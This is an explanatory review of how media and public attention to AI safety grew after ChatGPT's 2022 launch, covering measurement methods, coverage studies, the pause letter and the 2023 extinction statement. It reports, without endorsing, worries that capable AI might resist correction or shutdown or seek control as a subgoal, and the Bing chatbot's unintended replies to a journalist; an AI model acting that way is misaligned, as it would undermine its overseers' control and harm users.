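# Public and media attention to AI safety since 2023: how it rose and what drove it

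## Attention, concern and salience: what they mean and how they are measured

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. For years its researchers wrote mainly for one another. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free. Over the next four years, the idea that AI might cause a catastrophe became a common topic on front pages and in opinion polls and election campaigns.

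Much of the worry among AI safety researchers is about losing control of AI systems. Developers train these systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can end up pursuing something nobody intended, and a sufficiently capable one might resist being corrected or switched off. Researchers also worry about deliberate misuse, such as using AI to build biological weapons, attack computer networks or seize power. At the extreme, either could lead to human extinction or to people permanently losing control of their future, a possibility usually called existential risk from AI. AI researchers, among others, disagree about how likely this is.

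Whether the public has come to share these worries can depend on whether we measure attention, concern or salience. Attention is how much people discuss a subject or search for it. Concern is the share of people who say the subject worries them when a poll names it. Salience is how high the subject ranks among everything people could care about. For example, someone might read about AI every morning and tell a pollster that it worries them a great deal, but vote based only on the cost of rent.

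### How researchers measure each one

The most common measure of attention is a count of news articles, and the result depends heavily on which articles are counted. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) uses more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and measures the share each year that had at least one paragraph about AI. That share rose steeply from late 2009. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) counts only articles that a news database lists with AI as a main subject, in the *Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. It finds almost no coverage until 2015 and a rise beginning around 2016. The two extra newspapers may explain some of the difference, but more of it probably comes from the stricter definition, since passing mentions of AI could increase for years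 before newspapers ran many articles mainly about it.

Sorting the articles by tone or theme requires further judgement. Fast and Horvitz paid three online workers to label each paragraph, and accepted a label such as "loss of control" if at least one worker chose it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases. Other researchers save work by reading only headlines. Roe and Perkins (2023) did this for British newspapers in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, and acknowledge that headlines are meant to attract attention and sometimes mislead readers about the article. A study of headlines will therefore probably find more alarm than a study of full texts.

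Search volume is closer to a measure of what people do of their own accord. Google Trends, the usual source, reports a term's share of all searches in a chosen place and period, scaled so that the highest point is 100. It doesn't give absolute numbers, so a term can reach 100 even if very few people searched for it, and one huge spike makes all other changes look small. Search data also doesn't show why people searched. A student who wants help with an essay and a parent frightened by a news story may both type "AI".

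Pollsters measure concern with closed questions, which name a subject and offer fixed answers. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) wrote 71 short scenarios about AI, such as "AI considers humans as a threat", and had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts each rate a random 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Such ratings are useful for comparing scenarios, or experts with the public. They don't show how many people had thought about a scenario before the survey, and respondents can easily agree that something is worrying. The results also depend on how respondents are chosen. With a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the population and can estimate the error. An opt-in panel, which anyone can join, may contain too many people who spend a lot of time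 online and so, perhaps, with AI.

Salience is measured with an open question that doesn't name the subject. The American polling firm Gallup has for decades asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) describes economic conditions as a perennial worry in the answers, while nearly everything else comes and goes. Open questions can understate concern about AI, the opposite error from that of closed questions. A war or a jump in prices can push AI down the list without anyone worrying less about it. A respondent who fears that AI will take their job may just say "jobs", which the pollster then files under the economy. The number of people naming AI is also very small. In a random sample of 1,000, one per cent is ten people, and a rise from ten to twenty falls just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

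These measures can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a group of newspapers publishes 10,000 articles a month both before and after a new AI product comes out.

| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI per month | 100 | 1,000 |
| Articles about AI risk per month | 10 | 50 |
| Risk articles as a share of AI articles | 10% | 5% |
| Risk articles as a share of all articles | 0.1% | 0.5% |
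| People who say they worry about AI, when asked | 40% | 55% |
| People who name AI as the most important problem | 1% | 1% |

Risk coverage has grown fivefold, but its share of AI coverage has halved because articles about products, share prices and school essays grew even faster. A campaigner could accurately cite the share to argue that the press neglects the danger, and a company could accurately cite the count to argue that the press is obsessed with it. The count is the better measure of how many warnings a regular reader sees, and the share is the better measure of how likely a random AI article is to contain one. Survey results also depend on the question, since a majority say they are worried about AI but hardly anyone ranks it as the most important issue.

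Researchers disagree about what counts as a lot of coverage. Vicsek and colleagues point out that sociologists of technology look for relative growth, so they can call 50 articles a year hype if there were far fewer before, while communication researchers look at whether a subject takes up a substantial part of all the news.

### Four accounts of how attention moves

Agenda-setting is the effect of the amount of news about a subject on how important the public thinks it is. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press is often unable to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) later tested this idea. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly settled on a candidate.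 They asked each voter an open question about which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political news in the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political information. The emphasis on different issues in major news items correlated with voters' emphasis on them at +.967, where +1 is a perfect positive correlation.

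That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the tables name only five issues, and a near-perfect fit across a handful of points is weaker evidence than one across fifty. McCombs and Shaw also wrote that the correlations did not prove the effect. Voters and editors might have reacted to the same events, though McCombs and Shaw replied that voters had hardly any way to follow a national campaign except through the media. Editors might also have been covering what their audience already cared about, but the two replied that journalists and readers usually differ sharply over what counts as news. Later comparisons have mostly produced correlations of +.50 or better, and across the 1960s news magazine coverage correlated at +.78 with the answers to Gallup's question. The association is therefore solid, but the direction of cause is harder to establish. The "same events" objection is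 stronger for AI after 2022 than it was in Chapel Hill, because many millions of people have used AI themselves and don't need a newspaper to know that it exists.

If agenda-setting works for AI, a lasting rise in its share of the news should lead, after some delay, to more people naming it as an important problem. If coverage stayed high for a year or two and salience didn't change, or if salience rose first, that would count against the theory. Growth from a very small base is a poor test, because coverage can grow tenfold and still be a tiny share of the news. The theory doesn't predict whether people will support or oppose the technology.

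It also leaves open why coverage rises. One possible cause is a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem at the same time. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and used it loosely, for disasters but also for powerful symbols that catch on. Birkland's *After Disaster* studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and tightened the definition. As *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes it, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, the harm is or could be concentrated on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. It is called "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

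Without that word the theory would be circular, since any event could be called "focusing" once attention had gone up. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to choose the qualifying events from the definition alone before looking at the coverage. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of these events changed the dominant issues in their policy field, and that organised groups often fought afterwards to expand or contain the issue. Greater attention does not always lead to new law. DeLeo and colleagues contrast the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which broke a long deadlock and led to the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, with school shootings, which repeatedly capture attention but seldom change policy.

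If qualifying events did not increase coverage, that would count against the theory. A large rise without such an event would at least show that the theory is incomplete, and COVID-19 seems to be an example. DeLeo and colleagues judged that it fit the definition of a qualifying event poorly, because experts had expected a pandemic and it spread everywhere over many months. Yet it took over the agendas of Congress and the news media. Evidence of danger from AI could also build up gradually, through one test result after another.

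*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why the public can react very differently to hazards of similar size. It describes information about a hazard as a signal that passes through "stations" such as scientists, news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends. People at each station keep some parts, drop others, attach symbols and values, and pass on the result. The public's reactions (protest, lost sales, demands for regulation) then have further effects. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant released radioactivity that was unlikely to kill anyone, but it devastated the company that ran the plant and brought stricter rules for the whole industry. The same process can also weaken the public's response. The paper gives indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as examples of well-documented dangers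 that hardly interested the public.

Risk amplification has some experimental support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study by Moussaid and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the retelling amplified the risk. A standing complaint is that it is unclear what is supposed to be amplified. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* asks whether the risk becomes "louder or riskier", meaning whether coverage grows out of proportion or the danger itself increases. Amplification is harder to assess for AI. At Three Mile Island, engineers could estimate the radiation release and compare it with the reaction. There is no comparable measurement for human extinction, so there is no agreed figure against which to judge whether the public response is too large or too small.

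The route a message takes is easier to study. An elite cue is a public position taken by a politician, expert or executive that other people use to form their own. Brauner and colleagues cite Neri and Cozman's argument that experts' statements have amplified awareness of existential risk, a subject that may owe more to expert discussion than to actual incidents. If the amplification account is right, concern should depend a good deal on who passes the warning on. If concern closely tracked expert estimates no matter who spoke, that would count against the account. But a framework that allows concern to either grow or shrink can fit almost any single case after the fact, and Kasperson and colleagues left open whether a full theory could ever predict particular controversies.

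The economist Anthony Downs was more interested in what happens after the peak. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, proposed an issue-attention cycle, and the long extract in *Issue-attention cycle* sets out its five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but most of the public has not noticed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Often after dramatic events, people wake up to the problem and assume that society can fix it fairly soon.
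3. **Realising the cost.** A real solution turns out to need money and sacrifice, and part of the problem turns out to come from arrangements that benefit millions of people.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some push the thought away, some get bored, and a newer issue is usually arriving.
5. **Post-problem.** Interest comes back only in bursts. The agencies and programmes from the peak years mostly survive, though, and average attention stays above where it began.

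Downs did not think that every problem went through this cycle. The problems likely to do so hurt a minority, stem from something that benefits a majority or a powerful minority, and lack the drama to stay in the news unaided. Existential risk from AI resembles them in that the catastrophe has not happened and a great many people enjoy the technology. But it has more drama than traffic smog, one of his examples, because startling new versions of the technology come out every few months.

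His account implies that attention will fall while the problem is still largely unsolved. Attention that lasted a decade would count against it, as would a decline that came because governments had dealt with the problem. He let the length of each stage vary, so a defender can always say that the decline is still to come, and any test therefore needs a deadline. One early test, *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), measured government activity by changes in US federal organisations. Activity rose and fell in cycles, peaking with public concern or just after it. Later critics objected that new institutions can sustain attention, and that linked issues can revive or reduce attention to one another.

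### Coverage of AI before ChatGPT

Over the thirty years that Fast and Horvitz examined, optimistic articles about AI in the *New York Times* outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Coverage of AI fell after 1987 during the "AI winter", a slump that followed years of inflated promises, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose from late 2009, after a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where computer scientists had debated whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. By the mid-2010s the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than triple its level in the 1980s, but there were only 231 such mentions in three decades, an average of fewer than eight a year.

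The best-known warnings came in 2014. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that surpass human abilities and escape human control. In October the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI our biggest existential threat, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. No accident or disaster prompted these elite cues, but they left some trace in news coverage. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 *Times* article on why Musk and Hawking were worried, and list "doomsday" among the keywords that set AI articles apart in 2010–2015. They also found a similar rise in talk of losing control on Reddit. But in the news, such talk was a larger share of a very small total, since Vicsek and colleagues found that few articles in the three big American papers had AI as a main subject before 2016.

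Coverage then grew until 2019 and declined, well before ChatGPT, so it is hard to fit AI into a single rise and fall. It is also hard to say how much of the coverage in those years dealt with existential danger. Later researchers describe a 2018 study of 760 British articles, led by J. Scott Brennen, in two different ways. Roe and Perkins report that it found the press fixated on sensational existential threats, while Vicsek and colleagues cite it for the influence of business on AI coverage and the playing down of risk. Both could be right if companies supplied most of the stories and the occasional story about danger focused on apocalyptic outcomes.

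The picture for the last months before ChatGPT is much clearer, at least for the elite American press. Vicsek and colleagues had coders read 208 articles on AI from July 2021 to June 2022 in the same three newspapers. Benefits dominated in 46 per cent and costs in 37 per cent. The *Wall Street Journal*, which published nearly half of the articles, accounted for much of the good cheer; in the *Times* and the *Post*, costs came out ahead. Three-quarters of the articles cited someone from a company, and only eight cited an activist. Where everyone cited had a stake in the product under discussion, 71 per cent of the articles stressed benefits, against 12 per cent where nobody did. (This needn't mean that the sources swayed the reporters. A story about a promising product is likelier to quote its maker in the first place.)

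The most common complaint, made in just over half of these 208 articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Mass unemployment came up in five. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, though a *Post* columnist wondered whether "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern". The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and mostly when someone was dismissing them as hype.

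## The launch of ChatGPT, November 2022 to February 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) asked users for feedback and acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave convincing but wrong answers, followed harmful instructions or showed bias. The company didn't mention any danger to humanity. ChatGPT was an adjusted version of a model that had finished training early that year, so the technology wasn't especially new. For most people, the novelty was being able to ask it questions for free and judge the answers themselves.

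The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December and 100 million monthly users in January. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported for Reuters that no consumer application had ever grown faster. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). UBS relied on an analytics firm's data, so its figures are rough. But even if they were double the true numbers, tens of millions of people had used ChatGPT by the end of 2022.

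News coverage grew more slowly. CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* presents counts of online and television news from the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University. Reporters noticed the chatbot early, but online coverage didn't pick up until January and February 2023, about two months after the release. In those months, BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft added a ChatGPT-powered chatbot to its search engine Bing, and Google announced a rival called Bard. Television stations began running stories almost daily around the same time, with the business channel CNBC running the most. Among the cable news networks, CNN and Fox News gave ChatGPT more time than MSNBC did, and both covered its effects on education and jobs. Fox also raised concerns about political bias, and one host called ChatGPT a "woke superweapon".

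In mid-February the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a long conversation with the Bing chatbot, whose replies included a declaration of love, advice to leave his wife and a wish to be alive. Other headlines described "unhinged" messages to users. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the institute Data & Society, complained to CJR that such stories attribute thinking and knowing to a tool that isn't human. She had a point, because a system trained to predict the next word can produce a sentence about wanting to live without wanting anything. But the episode was still relevant to safety, because one of the world's largest companies had released a product that behaved in ways the company surely hadn't intended, and newspaper readers could see the transcripts. The coverage counts don't separate the Bing episode from the product launches around it, so nobody knows how much attention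 it drew by itself.

### What the new coverage was about

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of coverage before and after the launch. It uses 5,846 articles mentioning AI, collected through Google, from the six months on either side. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. The sample is therefore closer to what most people read than the elite newspapers in earlier studies.

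The abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but the paper's monthly averages rose a little over sixfold, from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. Even that may be somewhat too high, because the team searched after the period had ended and acknowledges signs that Google favours recent pages, though it doubts that this matters much. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles dated from before the launch. Fox may have ignored AI until then, or Google may have returned fewer of its older stories.

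Ryazanov and colleagues studied the content by looking for semantic frames. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a particular word brings to mind, together with the roles people and things play in it. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" signals a Warning frame, with "artists" as the speaker and the use of such images as the topic. This is narrower than what media researchers usually mean by a frame, which is the angle of a whole report. A program called LOME, trained on a hand-built catalogue of semantic frames, labelled all 49,120 sentences that explicitly mentioned AI and found about 420,000 frames. The rates below are the paper's counts divided by the total for each period.

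| Frames per 10,000 | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Statement (someone says something) | 254 | 350 |
| Leadership (chief executives, ministers and so on) | 62 | 106 |
| All 19 danger-related frames | 176 | 219 |
| Warning | 8 | 23 |
| Risky situation | 24 | 44 |
| Catastrophe | 13 | 12 |

The team concludes from the growth in the Statement and Leadership frames that experts and leaders had become more prominent in the coverage. The evidence is good for leaders but weaker for experts, because the team didn't systematically check who was speaking, and some of the new "speakers" were chatbots, as in "the AI wrote".

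Danger-related frames cover words about risk, harm, crime, weapons and deception. The share of articles with at least one such frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Some of that increase may have occurred because the average article mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times after the launch compared with 8.8 before it, and each extra sentence about AI is another chance for a danger word to appear. But danger frames also grew as a share of all frames, which extra mentions can't explain, so the language did become more fearful. For a regular reader, the growth in the number of AI articles mattered more than the change in tone. Articles with some danger language rose from about 50 a month to about 377, and roughly four-fifths of that growth would have happened even if their share had stayed at 37.7 per cent.

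A sentence with a danger word near "AI" may be about AI that protects people, such as software that catches fraudsters. So two members of the team read 400 randomly chosen sentences with danger frames, half from each period, and marked whether AI was the source of the danger, was helping against it, or was neither. They agreed on more than three-quarters of the sentences. Between the earlier and later periods, the share of sentences with AI as the source of danger rose from 35 to 64 per cent in one coder's judgement and from 31 to 67.5 per cent in the other's. This is stronger evidence of a change than the automatic counts, because the coders judged what each sentence meant.

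Much of the increase came from specific misuse such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. Vague threats also roughly doubled as a share of the sentences, to between 28 and 31 per cent depending on the coder, and some of these may have been about extinction. Still, most of the new coverage was not about catastrophe. More than half of the later articles had no danger frame in their sentences about AI, and the Catastrophe frame, which covers disasters of any kind, didn't become more common. The term "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, appeared in about 1.9 per cent of articles in both periods, although the number of articles using it rose from 15 to 100. An article can also warn about extinction without using the term.

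ChatGPT cannot account for all of the change in tone. The study's period ran until the end of May 2023, so its last two months fell after the pause letter, an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems. That letter and the reactions to it must account for some of the threefold growth in the Warning frame. The team makes no formal claim about causes, but it believes the launch almost certainly caused the increase in the number of articles.

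### Who wrote about long-term risk in Sweden

Opinion pieces are a better guide than news reports to who was raising the alarm, because their authors sign them, while news reports mix the views of reporters and sources. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. It sorted them by whether the main argument concerned a short-term risk (a concrete present problem, such as racial bias in police facial recognition), a long-term risk (hypothetical or existential) or no risk.

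| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academics together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Campaign groups and other NGOs | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| **Total** | **11** | **31** | **32** |

(The group totals printed in the paper differ from these rows by one or two articles for every group except academics.)

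The number of pieces increased markedly from January 2023. Most of the growth was in pieces about short-term risk, while those about long-term risk increased more modestly. No politician, NGO author or computer scientist made a long-term risk the main argument. Computer science was the most common academic discipline, and 13 of the 15 entries for computer scientists were for pieces about short-term risk. The long-term pieces came mainly from mathematicians, economists and philosophers, but one mathematician wrote four of the eleven, enough to affect the pattern in such a small sample.

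Swedish readers could follow an argument about extinction before the pause letter. On 18 February 2023 the daily *Göteborgs-Posten* ran a piece accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, arguing that ChatGPT was only a small step from artificial general intelligence. Six days later it published a piece titled, roughly, "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Bruinsma and colleagues disclose that one of their team, the computer scientist Moa Johansson, co-wrote the second piece, and another coder classified it. But the three coders divided the articles among themselves and report no test of how often they would have agreed, which matters because the line between a distant danger and a present one is so blurred.

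The study counts what editors printed and doesn't measure what readers believed. It suggests that elite cues about existential risk were scarce in Sweden and came from outside party politics. Bruinsma and colleagues find this unusual because Swedish voters have traditionally taken their views on technical subjects from the parties.

### Whether coverage changed people's views

A Dutch study came closer to tracking how news affected individual readers. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) asked whether newspapers were creating a moral panic, a burst of hostile public alarm that exaggerates a threat. They surveyed the same panel of Dutch adults four times between January and October 2023 and collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from eleven news brands.

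They then estimated how much of this coverage each person had seen. For each outlet, they multiplied the number of days a week the person used it by the number of articles about ChatGPT it had published in the four weeks before the survey, then added up the results. To estimate exposure to good or bad news about ChatGPT, they also multiplied each outlet's figure by the average tone of its articles. Software had graded the tone of each sentence mentioning ChatGPT, and its grades matched a human coder's fairly well.

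In January and February, 56 per cent of the panel had heard of ChatGPT, and by September and October 88 per cent had. News coverage seems to have contributed to the increase. Among people who hadn't heard of ChatGPT by one survey, the statistical model predicts that 45 per cent of those with fairly low news exposure would have heard of it by the next, against 54 per cent of those with fairly high exposure. The model allows for age, education, use of social media and several other differences.

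But the researchers found no effect on opinion. People whose usual outlets were more negative about ChatGPT did not become more likely to expect it to make society worse, and people whose outlets used stronger language about it did not come to expect a larger impact. This fits Cohen's remark about the limits of the press's influence.

Dubèl and colleagues found no moral panic either. The tone of the coverage stayed about the same, and opinions of ChatGPT improved slightly over time. This finding depends partly on the starting point, because their model compares each answer with the same person's previous one and so can only follow opinion from the second survey onwards. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (better), the average answer fell from 3.58 in January and February to 3.32 in March and April, then recovered to 3.59 by the autumn. Expectations of a large impact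 also rose between the first two surveys. Worry may therefore have risen slightly in the spring, though some of the dip could have come from people who had only just heard of ChatGPT, whose answers were added to the average in each survey.

The finding that coverage didn't move opinion is also weaker than it sounds. People's usual reading habits are only a rough guide to which articles they read, and a poor measure of exposure makes an effect hard to detect. The tone scores left out television and social media. The panel wasn't a probability sample, and asking people about ChatGPT several times may have made some of them aware of it. The survey asked only about ChatGPT, not about AI in general. In the United States, Pew Research Center polls showed concern about AI rising during 2023.

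### The charge of hype

Many critics thought that the press was simply advertising the technology. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, said research showed that AI coverage was industry-led and "generally positive, even uncritical". One of the main studies it cited, Brennen's British study of 2018, was published four years before ChatGPT and found that nearly 60 per cent of articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. For the period after the launch, Vicsek and colleagues mention both a preprint that found positive coverage still dominant and studies that found more emphasis on risk.

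João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined reporting on AI in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their results. All three papers showed some fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but they also reported struggles over AI between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and often compared it with nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães and Smit found that the papers assumed AI would transform society whatever anyone did, though the direction of the change remained open. Magalhães thinks this assumption served the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance to the way companies were developing AI.

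If hype means enthusiasm, both this study and the work on semantic frames are evidence against the charge of hype, at least for the outlets they cover. But some critics also object to exaggerated fear. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute told CJR that early coverage of a technology often splits into apocalypse and utopia before becoming more sober. A critic like him could see a comparison with nuclear weapons as hype too, but would need to show that the comparison is wrong, which can't be done by counting articles.

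### Did use of the product cause the first rise?

The obvious explanation for the rise is that millions of people tried ChatGPT and the news media followed. The timing fits, since tens of millions of people were using ChatGPT by the end of December and heavy coverage began in January and February. The pause letter, the first big organised warning, came only in late March, so it can't have caused the initial rise. Individual warnings appeared earlier, as in Gothenburg, but there were too few to explain a sixfold increase across 18 large news sites. Much of the coverage was about schools, jobs, companies and fraud, which also fits this explanation. The underlying model was older than ChatGPT, and if a technical breakthrough had caused the rise, the coverage should have come when the laboratory achieved it.

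The effect of use is harder to separate from that of business news. Coverage took off just as Microsoft and Google were announcing their own chatbots, and CNBC, a channel for investors, gave ChatGPT the most airtime. But ChatGPT's popularity probably drove some of this business news. According to the *New York Times*, Google's chief executive had declared a "code red" over the threat to the company's search business from ChatGPT, which would hardly have been a threat without users. News could also bring in users, as the Dutch results on awareness suggest, and the record number of users was itself news in early February. Most plausibly, use started a loop in which popularity and news increased each other, and rival companies and the press then sped it up.

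Public access to AI tools was not enough by itself to drive up coverage. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had opened to outside users by the summer of 2022 and produced a wave of stories. Ryazanov and colleagues found that more than a fifth of the pre-launch sentences describing AI in human terms repeated one gimmick, in which AI "thinks" a celebrity will look a certain way at 50 or 60. Yet total coverage stayed at 132 articles a month. ChatGPT could do homework and office tasks, which probably gave far more people a reason to use it and to worry about it. Burrell suggested that it also drew coverage because a machine that writes directly affects journalists.

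The launch fits poorly with the definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, and politicians learned of it at about the same time as everyone else, but it did no visible harm and wasn't concentrated on any particular place or community. The Bing conversations came a little closer because they showed the public a system that its maker couldn't fully control, but coverage was already climbing by then.

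## The warnings of spring 2023: the pause letter and the extinction statement

In the spring of 2023, people who feared a catastrophe from AI twice issued joint public statements signed by many well-known people. For years before that, they had mostly made their case individually, in books, interviews and occasional opinion pieces.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, released the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4, a stronger successor to the model behind ChatGPT. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other AI research could continue, and people could keep using existing products. The pause had to be verifiable and cover all the main developers, and the letter called on governments to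 impose one if the laboratories couldn't arrange it quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

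The institute argued that development should stop because nobody, including the systems' developers, could understand, predict or reliably control them. It wanted developers to be confident that a powerful system was safe before they built it, instead of waiting for critics to show that it was dangerous. It posed four questions about the stakes, covering floods of propaganda, the automation of all jobs, machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the loss of control over civilisation. These worries ranged from familiar to existential, but the letter's main demand applied only to the most advanced systems.

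Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the pause letter on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later reached 31,810. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, advised on the text and signed it. Few signatories worked at the leading AI laboratories.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and people maliciously added false names before the institute was ready to check them. An officer of the institute confirmed to Pirate Wires that the signatures of Bill Gates and Sam Altman were fake (*"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*). Altman was OpenAI's chief executive, so his name made it look as if he wanted his own company to stop. The institute removed the fakes and tightened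 its checks, but the mistake gave reporters an easy reason to doubt the list of signatories.

The central demand was also vague. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. The institute answered that the computation used in training is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. A threshold would have worked as a rule, but the letter didn't contain one. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

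Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades trying to persuade the industry of the danger, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. In TIME on 29 March, he argued that the critical moment would come when AI became much smarter than people, and that a laboratory might pass it without noticing. He said nobody knew how to make such a system care about human beings. One that didn't care would use the world for its own purposes, people would be unable to stop it, and "literally everyone on Earth will die". Engineers normally learn from their failures, he argued, but the first serious failure here would leave nobody alive to learn from it. His conclusion depends heavily on this last step, and is much less certain if weaker systems fail in similar ways but do less damage, because developers would then get many tries.

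Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on computing power that would fall over time. He wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre and run some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. He replied two days later that he had meant accepting the risk that another country would retaliate with nuclear weapons, and that he still opposed using them first. The article brought the most extreme version of the warning to a mass audience, and its most frightening sentence was easy to quote out of context.

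Other critics thought the letter focused on the wrong danger. Its first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Mitchell and others about the harms of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, welcomed some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They pointed to companies exploiting workers and taking data without permission, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They also disliked the phrase "powerful digital minds" because they thought such language leads people to trust chatbots too readily and to hold the machine responsible instead of the company that built it. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, and they wanted those affected, such as artists and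 gig workers, to have a say.

Their claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is overstated, since the institute had raised propaganda, job losses and liability. But it had not mentioned the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies or the artists whose work those companies use. A pause on training GPT-4's successors would have done little to help either group.

### Hinton, Altman and the extinction statement

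On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, announced that he had left Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him as saying that he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering how this affected Google, and that the company had acted "very responsibly". He also gave his age, 75, as part of the reason for leaving.

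At a conference that Brown covered in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton said he had changed his mind about how machines compare with brains. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than brains, but he was now struck that many copies of a model can instantly share what any of them learns, while one person can only teach another slowly. He feared that someone would give these systems the ability to set their own subgoals, and that they would soon find that gaining more control helps with almost any goal. He had no solution. He said that stopping development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect this when companies and countries were competing.

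Hinton's warning was an unusually strong elite cue because he had helped invent the technology, was revising his own opinion, and no longer had an employer to protect. None of this shows that he was right, but it made him hard to dismiss as an outsider or a salesman.

Altman was easier to suspect of salesmanship. On 16 May he told a US Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", asked for regulation, and supported government licences for companies that make the largest models. A week before the extinction statement, he and two colleagues proposed an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, described the odd position of executives who were racing to build a technology they said posed grave risks.

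On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people signed it at first, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

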